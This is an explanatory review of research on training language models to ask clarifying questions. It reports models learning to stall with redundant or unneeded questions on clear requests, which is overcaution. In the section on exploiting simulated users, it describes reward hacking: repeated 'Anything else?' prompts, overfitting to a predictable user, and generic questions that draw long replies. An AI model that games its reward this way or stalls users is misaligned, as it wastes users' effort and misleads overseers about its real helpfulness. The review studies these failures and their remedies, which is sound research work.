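| Model | Incomplete questions: accuracy | Incomplete questions: redundant | False claims: accuracy | False claims: redundant | Asked about vague tasks | Answered clear tasks directly |
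|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.332 | 0.003 | 0.443 | 0.008 | 0.647 | 1.000 |
| Trained on incomplete questions | 0.615 | 0.030 | 0.628 | 0.210 | 0.941 | 0.625 |
| Trained on false claims | 0.617 | 0.141 | 0.548 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 0.332 to 0.615. That is higher than GPT-4.1 (0.495) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.567), though neither had special training for this test. Training the model to imitate example dialogues raised accuracy only to 0.425 and led to more redundant questions (0.111) than reinforcement learning did.

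Asking accounts for only part of the gain, because the same training also raised accuracy on complete exam questions, where the model had nothing to ask about. On the medical exam, for example, accuracy on complete questions rose from 0.653 to 0.936. The effect of asking is easier to isolate in mathematics, where accuracy hardly changed on complete problems (0.760 to 0.780) but rose from 0.422 to 0.730 on incomplete ones. Most of the improvement on incomplete problems must come from finding out what was missing and using it.

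The model trained on incomplete questions asked few redundant clarifying questions when tested on the same kind of task, so it stalled less than we would expect from the reward formula. The turn limit may explain this. An incomplete question has 3.7 checkpoints on average, and a model that needs two turns to cover them must answer on the third, which leaves no extra turn for stalling.

Questions with false claims have only 2.3 checkpoints on average, and the model can cover them without the user's help. In a sample conversation about metformin, the assistant corrects the false claim in its first message but then asks whether the user really meant metformin. It answers only after the user confirms, though it could have answered immediately. The reward encourages this, and the model trained on questions with false claims asked redundant questions in 46.3% of conversations. On medical questions,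 the rate was 68.8%.

That extra caution didn't produce better answers. The model trained on false claims corrected every claim in 89.4% of its conversations, compared with 64.1% for the model trained on incomplete questions, but its accuracy was lower (0.548 against 0.628). It did better than the other model under a stricter protocol that requires the first message to contain only clarification. But that protocol rewards waiting a turn, so the result is weak evidence that waiting helps users.

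The results for clear tasks could be due to chance, because the test probably included very few of them. The published rates are all multiples of one eighth for clear tasks and one seventeenth for vague ones, so there were probably 8 clear tasks and 17 vague ones. If so, the model whose rate fell from 1.000 to 0.625 asked about three clear tasks, and the one whose rate fell to 0.500 asked about four. The results do agree with CollabLLM's on a much larger test, in which the share of clear questions answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

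Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the loss but treat it as a secondary matter of efficiency, saying that this caution "can be tuned depending on the interaction-cost budget." That is plausible, but they didn't test different reward values, which they list among the study's limitations. Smaller penalties might reduce the effect, but training will still favor delay as long as answering promptly scores lower than asking another question.

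The reward for a question is also noisy, which makes tuning harder. When Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same conversations, each pair's verdicts on whether the final answer was right agreed at least 96% of the time, but their scores for earlier turns agreed only 60–80% of the time. A useful question can therefore receive a reward of −0.8, and a useless one 0.8, depending on the judge.

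### Charging for questions

The most direct remedy is to score the answer the same way at every turn and subtract a fixed penalty for each question. This is stronger than the tie rule in double-turn preferences. In the chest pain example, with a penalty of 0.1, a correct answer in the second turn would earn 0.9, and repeating the question before answering would reduce this to 0.8.

GRPO makes even a small penalty for asking questions effective on clear requests. Suppose the model answers a clear request correctly in all eight attempts but asks an unnecessary question in two of them. The scores are six 1s and two 0.9s. After GRPO divides by their spread, the attempts with a question have an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, which strongly discourages asking. Since the same division also discourages useful questions when every attempt fails, the penalty works best when the model already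 succeeds fairly often.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, training with a penalty of 0.1 never led to stalling, but it sometimes led the model to answer too early. The model first learned by imitation to ask the right number of questions in 98% of cases. In one of five GRPO runs, it then began answering after just one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. The model trained with ArCHer, a method that uses a critic to score each reply, also tended to answer one question too early.

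*When to Ask, When to Answer* proposes a method, BACE, that avoided this by training only a small component. A frozen model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and the component chooses between them. In over 99% of its decisions, the component asked if more than one item was still possible and answered otherwise. This rule is easier to follow in the test than in real life, because the model receives a list of possible items, which contains only one item when the request is clear, and the simulated customer answers every question exactly.

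A model can get around a fixed penalty per question by putting several questions into one message. Scale Labs discourages large numbers of questions differently, with a measure called ASK-F1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that were about something that really blocked the task and the share of those blockers that the agent found. Suppose a task has two blockers. An agent that asks 20 questions and finds both has shares of 0.1 and 1, and scores 0.18. An agent that asks two questions and finds one blocker scores 0.5. Scale Labs reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this measure improved both its requests for help and its success on tasks.

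ASK-F1 can only score tasks that contain blockers, so a developer still has to separately count the questions a model asks on clear tasks. It also gives every blocker the same weight, so it can't replace the break-even rule when one missing detail matters much more than another.

### Turn limits and clear examples

A limit on turns, with a forced answer at the end, guarantees that a conversation finishes but doesn't teach the model to finish early. With AskBench's reward, the model can even learn to wait for the limit before answering. RegretBench's extra penalty for failing to answer before the limit is better, although a policy could avoid it by always answering one turn earlier. Turn limits are most useful for stopping conversations that have gone wrong, combined with a penalty for each question to encourage shorter conversations.

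Clear examples help only if they look like the ambiguous ones, as the clear twin of the Portland request does. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, about two thirds of the real training cases are clear, and after imitation the model asked no questions on the clear test cases. But it could tell whether to ask from the length of the item list, so this result is little evidence that it could recognise a clear request from its wording. Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, subtracts 0.3 when the model asks a question about a clear request, yet one model trained with it still asked questions on 26% of clear requests. Clear examples and a penalty may therefore not be enough if the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

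### A policy that takes the cost as an input

Any fixed cost will be wrong for some users. A driver using a voice assistant might prefer a short question to a long answer, while someone at a desk might want several answers at once. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* trains one model for all of these cases by stating the costs in its prompt. The reward is

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

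Accuracy is an overlap score from 0 to 100. During training, α is 0, 2 or 20, and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. Besides asking or guessing, the model can answer several readings of the request at once, such as "PDX for Oregon, PWM for Maine". This can avoid the need for a question in trivia, but an agent booking travel can't usefully buy a ticket for each reading.

For each request and pair of costs, the program samples many conversations with a simulated user. It finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all the meanings the user might have had, then trains the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Without this averaging, a lucky guess would look like a good decision. The researchers repeated this process three times with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

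The table shows how often each model asked a question on the trivia test as the stated cost rose.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the prompt raised the penalty for asking, when it should have asked less. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less, so newer models may need less training to follow such a prompt. The trained model responded most strongly, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties that weren't in its training data.

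The trained model still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear trivia questions, compared with 40% of the ambiguous ones. Part of this is harmless by the reward's own standard, because a third of the settings have no penalty for asking. In hindsight, the best-scoring actions for each request would have included asking on 20% of the clear questions and 36% of the ambiguous ones. The trained model asked somewhat too often, but much less often than the untrained model, which asked on 65% of the clear questions.

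The model also made many wrong decisions that the averages don't show. Raising the stated cost from 0 to 20 changed the best choice for some requests but not others. On trivia, the model made the right change in 45% of the cases that needed one, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On questions about financial tables, the figures were 62% and 58%. The stated cost works well for controlling how much the model asks overall, but less well for getting it to ask at the right moments.

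This is the best available support for the idea that caution can be tuned. It worked because the model trained with many different costs and could answer immediately without an automatic penalty. The test allowed only one question per conversation, so it can't show whether a stated cost would prevent repeated questions or stalling. Someone also has to choose α, and the researchers leave inferring it from users' behaviour to later work.

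### Training with users who lose patience

A developer can let the simulated user stop answering instead of subtracting a penalty. Pranav M R and colleagues tried this with their image descriptions. They trained one version of the model with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who might stop earlier. If the model was allowed *B* questions, the chance that the impatient user would answer no more than *b* of them was (*b*/*B*)^1.5. With ten questions allowed, this user would stop after five or fewer about 35% of the time.

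Training with impatient users, who may leave at any moment, gave no clear advantage in the tests, even though it should teach a model to ask the most valuable questions first. When the test user was impatient, the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1% of the hidden details, and the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%. When the models could also decide when to stop, the figures were 61.9% and 57.7%.

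The reward may be partly responsible, because it counted every hidden detail equally, so asking about the important ones first did not raise it. A fairer test of the idea would need tasks in which some details matter far more than others, as the city does in a flight booking.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained model with 76 people, who each tried to recreate pictures by describing them to an assistant. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions, and the participant could end the questioning at any time.

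| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The final images were also slightly closer to the originals with the trained model. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more. Adjusted for differences between pictures, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Counting only the questions would therefore exaggerate how much effort the training saved, and a developer who penalizes questions should probably penalize their length too.

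The participants may have stopped earlier because they had already said what mattered, as Pranav M R and colleagues suggest, or because longer questions were more tiring. The better images favour the first explanation, but the researchers didn't ask participants how much effort the conversations took.

Participants in this study decided when to stop, so the assistant never had to. A travel agent could give users the same control with a "Book it now" button, which would let them end any stalling. But the agent could still start with an unnecessary question when the user's request was already clear.

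## How models exploit simulated users

If some phrase reliably gets the simulated user to reveal the hidden goal, training will reinforce that phrase, whether or not it would work on a person. If it wouldn't, the training score rises but the model serves real users no better, which is a form of reward hacking. Stalling and over-asking can come from the reward formula even when the simulated user behaves perfectly, but the exploits below depend at least partly on how the simulated user replies.

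### Vague questions

Deng and colleagues found a simple exploit in preliminary experiments with their clarifier, the small model that questions the user on an agent's behalf. They first trained it with τ-bench's standard simulated user, which is instructed to reveal information gradually. When the clarifier asked whether there was anything to add, the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its goal. Each new part made the goal more probable and so earned an information-gain reward, and the clarifier soon asked little else.

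This seems to have resulted from a combination of two causes. Assistant models are cooperative by default, so they try to give a useful answer even to an empty question. The simulated user was also instructed, for realism, to reveal information gradually, so it always had something left for the next vague question.

If the agent asks "Anything else?" twice after the Portland request, the simulated user might answer "I'd like to fly on Friday" and then "I'm going to Maine." The agent then buys the right ticket without detecting that "Portland" is ambiguous. A real traveller who hadn't thought of the other Portland would say "No, that's all" and might get a ticket to Oregon. The simulated user can answer the vague question because its prompt contains the whole goal, which lets it pick out details it hasn't mentioned yet.

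This exploit is easy to spot in transcripts because the same question appears in unrelated tasks and several times in one conversation. It can't be detected from the reward, which is high. Deng and colleagues also saw unnatural loops in the dialogue, and found that repeating the question failed in harder situations where the agent needed one particular constraint. They give no figures for any of this.

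Their remedy was a stricter prompt for the simulated user during training. They kept the standard prompt for testing.

| Situation | Standard prompt (testing) | Strict prompt (training) |
|---|---|---|
| The question is vague | No special rule | Say "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or ask for a more specific question |
| The question is specific | No special rule | Prefer it to a vague one |
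| The message is a placeholder or out of character | No special rule | Say "Who are you talking to?" |
| The goal doesn't contain the answer | Say you don't remember | Say you don't remember |
| The goal is complete | End the conversation | No special rule |

The rule about placeholders probably deals with a second exploit. The clarifier's prompt shows the required format with dummy text where the question should go. A small model can copy that text instead of writing a question, and a cooperative user might still answer. In CIGAsk, Li and colleagues instead subtract 0.3 from the reward for each malformed question.

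The strict prompt also has a weakness, because it lets the simulated user say "No, that's all" when the user still has something to say. This false reply could teach the policy that a request is complete when it isn't. The prompt also lets the simulated user ask for a more specific question, which is honest and reveals just as little, so a developer copying the prompt could remove "No, that's all".

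Testing with the standard prompt was reasonable because a clarifier that still relied on vague questions could have used them freely. The trained clarifier asked far fewer questions than the untrained one, so it evidently wasn't stuck in a loop. However, the results don't include a clarifier trained with the standard prompt, so we can't tell how much the strict prompt contributed to success.

A simulated user can also make vague questions useless by repeating the request. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model that was prompted but not trained with their method asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeated that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked about the period instead and answered correctly.

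### Predictable replies

An exploit can be much harder to notice if it depends on how one model phrases things. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such exploits by varying how predictable the simulated user was. Their tasks resemble those in τ-bench. Each has a database that rejects forbidden changes, and an attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. The policy therefore had no judge to exploit, but it could still learn how to get hints from the simulated user.

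The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user each time. They changed only the simulated user's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. If *p* is a token's ordinary probability, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At a temperature of 1, the model uses its ordinary probabilities. At 0.1, it raises each one to the tenth power before rescaling them, so it nearly always chooses the most likely token.

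Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the simulated user would answer "Oregon or Maine?" with "Maine" 60% of the time and "Portland, Maine" 40% of the time. If we treat each answer as one token, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds of "Maine" from 1.5:1 to about 58:1, so the user gives that answer more than 98% of the time. A policy that finds a phrasing that draws a favourable reply will then get the same reply almost every time it uses that phrasing.

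The policy trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both policies on τ²-bench at different points in training, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and separately with GPT-4.1, which neither policy had encountered in training.

| Temperature of the training user | Training reward | τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 | τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
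| 0.1 | Higher, and levelled off sooner | Stayed high | Rose, then fell; in retail, the peak came at around step 600–700 and a sharp drop followed |
| 1.0 | Lower | No decline | Steady or improving, and eventually higher than the other policy's |

The drop with GPT-4.1 is better evidence of an exploit than the higher training reward, which could also come from a user at low temperature making fewer mistakes and so making the tasks easier. The policy still did well with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it had probably become too specialised in one user rather than worse in general. The experiment doesn't identify which of the user's habits the policy had learned to exploit, and it seems to rest on one training run at each temperature.

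The developer can see the warning sign only by testing with a second user throughout training. A single test at step 600 would have measured the policy near its best and missed the decline.

Raising the simulated user's temperature is an easy remedy, but it mainly varies the wording. At a temperature of 1, the user is still the same model with the same instructions, and would probably still reveal more when asked "Anything else?" Zeng and colleagues call raising the temperature an initial step, and suggest using several different models as the user, varied personas, and users who behave imperfectly or interrupt.

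The smaller experiment also affects how to read other results, including the paper's own. The paper's best model solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. Training used a temperature of 1, which held up with GPT-4.1 in the smaller experiment. But that experiment also showed that testing with the training user can miss the problem, so the 79.5% score doesn't rule it out.

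### Long replies

InfoPO's information reward measures how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. A long reply may therefore increase the reward simply because it gives the agent more to react to. If "Tell me about your trip" produces a paragraph about a cousin's wedding, the agent's next message will probably mention the wedding. That message is far more probable with the reply than without it, so the question earns a reward even if the agent still doesn't know whether to book a trip to Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine.

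Kong and colleagues tested whether their policy had learned to do this. They compared targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail the task needs (such as an order number), with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" They also tested a version without the variance gate, the part of InfoPO that gives the information reward less weight when the attempts in a group have different outcomes.

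| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
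| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The row on similar response lengths is the length-matched comparison. Kong and colleagues paired each targeted question with a generic one that got a response of about the same length, subtracted the generic question's reward from the targeted one's, and averaged the differences. For example, a pair with rewards of 0.5 for the targeted question and 0.2 for the generic one would contribute 0.3. Response length can't explain any gap that remains after this matching.

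With the full method, the gap was 0.319, about twice the unmatched difference of 0.156, so targeted questions didn't get higher rewards just by drawing longer responses. Length also explains only about 2.5% of the variation in reward (a correlation of 0.157).

Without the gate, generic questions received slightly higher rewards than targeted ones. Matching for length didn't remove this advantage, so something other than length must have contributed to it. The simulated user may have volunteered useful facts in reply, as it did for Deng and colleagues' clarifier.

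The problem showed up as longer conversations and a larger number of generic questions among the best-rewarded turns. The gate was the remedy, but even with it, generic questions received more than half as much reward as targeted ones, so a developer who uses this reward should keep counting generic questions.

### Testing with a held-out simulated user

The first check is to test the policy with a simulated user that was not used in training. The developer should also test the untrained model with this user, because a lower score may only mean that the new user is harder to work with. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70% with the training user. With the new user, a rise from 30% to 60% would mean that the whole 30-point gain carried over, while a rise from 30% to 40% would mean that only a third of it did.

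Kong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and then tested it with two alternatives in that role. The scores are averages over each benchmark's measures.

| User in the test | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved prompt | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

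The scores didn't fall, which is mildly reassuring. But both alternative users were meant to be more reliable, and a better user can raise any agent's score, especially on τ²-bench, where the user sometimes has to operate tools. The improved ColBench prompt tells the user to offer extra relevant information when the agent is making progress. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show how much of the gain from training carried over to the alternative users.

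Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and report that their main result held when they replaced it with an open model about the size of the policy. They add that the simulated user was still cooperative and accurate, and that they haven't studied noisy or human replies.

Changing the model that simulates the user can't reveal a habit that the old and new models share. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 come from the same company, and most assistant models are cooperative. If both were given τ-bench's standard prompt, a policy that kept asking "Anything else?" might do equally well with either. The developer should therefore also change the user's behaviour, for example by training the policy with the standard prompt and testing it with the strict one.

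A held-out simulated user also stops being held out once the developer uses its scores to decide when to stop training, so the final test needs a different simulated user.

### Changing the judge

A second check is to have a different model score the conversations. This matters most for AskBench, where Zhao and colleagues used one frozen model to play the user, grade the answers and supply the training reward. If that model overrates some style of question, the policy can learn that style and then get a high test score from the same model.

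The paper's checks with other judges suggest that verdicts on final answers are stable, although they aren't a full audit of the judge's biases. The gain in accuracy therefore probably doesn't depend much on which judge was used. Training also raised the share of answers given after the model had resolved every missing detail, from 21.4% to 67.9%. That figure probably depends more on the choice of judge, because the judge has to assess the model's questions as well as its answer.

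A new judge that reads finished conversations can't detect that a simulated user revealed too much, because the conversation contains only a question, a helpful reply and a correct answer. Judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for polite and thorough questions, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the questions were good.

It is better to avoid a language model judge where possible. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on false claims rose from 30.9% to 78.1% on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 70.1%. That is a surprisingly large gain for a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning to correct its users. A program that compares the chosen letters with the answer key could rule out a lenient judge as the explanation, but not an overlap between the training and test questions.

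### Reading the transcripts

Scores can't show how the policy got its information, so somebody has to read the conversations. Kong and colleagues' analysis suggests starting with the 10% of turns with the highest reward. Whoever reads them should look for questions that recur across unrelated tasks, and for replies that contain more than the question asked for.

Deng and colleagues' example of a good question, about how to pay for the sneaker exchange, shows why the replies matter. The simulated user named the gift card, but also repeated the size, colour and material of both the old pair and the new one. These details are all part of the hidden goal, so repeating them may have added to the reward.

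Reading the conversations can also reveal questions that achieved little. In a case that Deng and colleagues count as a success, a customer said that their travel insurance was "already added but not showing". The clarifier asked whether the reservation included insurance. The agent then looked up the reservation, which it could have done without asking, found no insurance, and passed the case to a human.

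Transcripts are less useful for detecting exploits like the one Zeng and colleagues studied, because a conversation may look normal even if the policy has learned that a certain phrasing works well on DeepSeek-V3.2.

### A trial with people

A trial with people comes last because it is slow and expensive, and it can detect only fairly large effects. If two assistants each succeed about half the time in 100 conversations, their success rates must differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting Deng and colleagues' average gain of 3.7 points would take roughly 1,100 conversations per assistant.

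The trial should include the untrained model, and participants shouldn't know which assistant they have. It should also measure results separately from satisfaction, since people tend to be more satisfied after answering an assistant's questions, even when its final answer contains a mistake.

How participants learn their goal also matters. If the researchers give them a written list of details, they can answer "Anything else?" by reading out the next item, as the simulated user did, and the exploit will appear to work on people. Participants who bring their own errands won't have such a list, but the researchers won't have a record of the right result, so they have to ask each person afterwards whether the ticket was the one they wanted.
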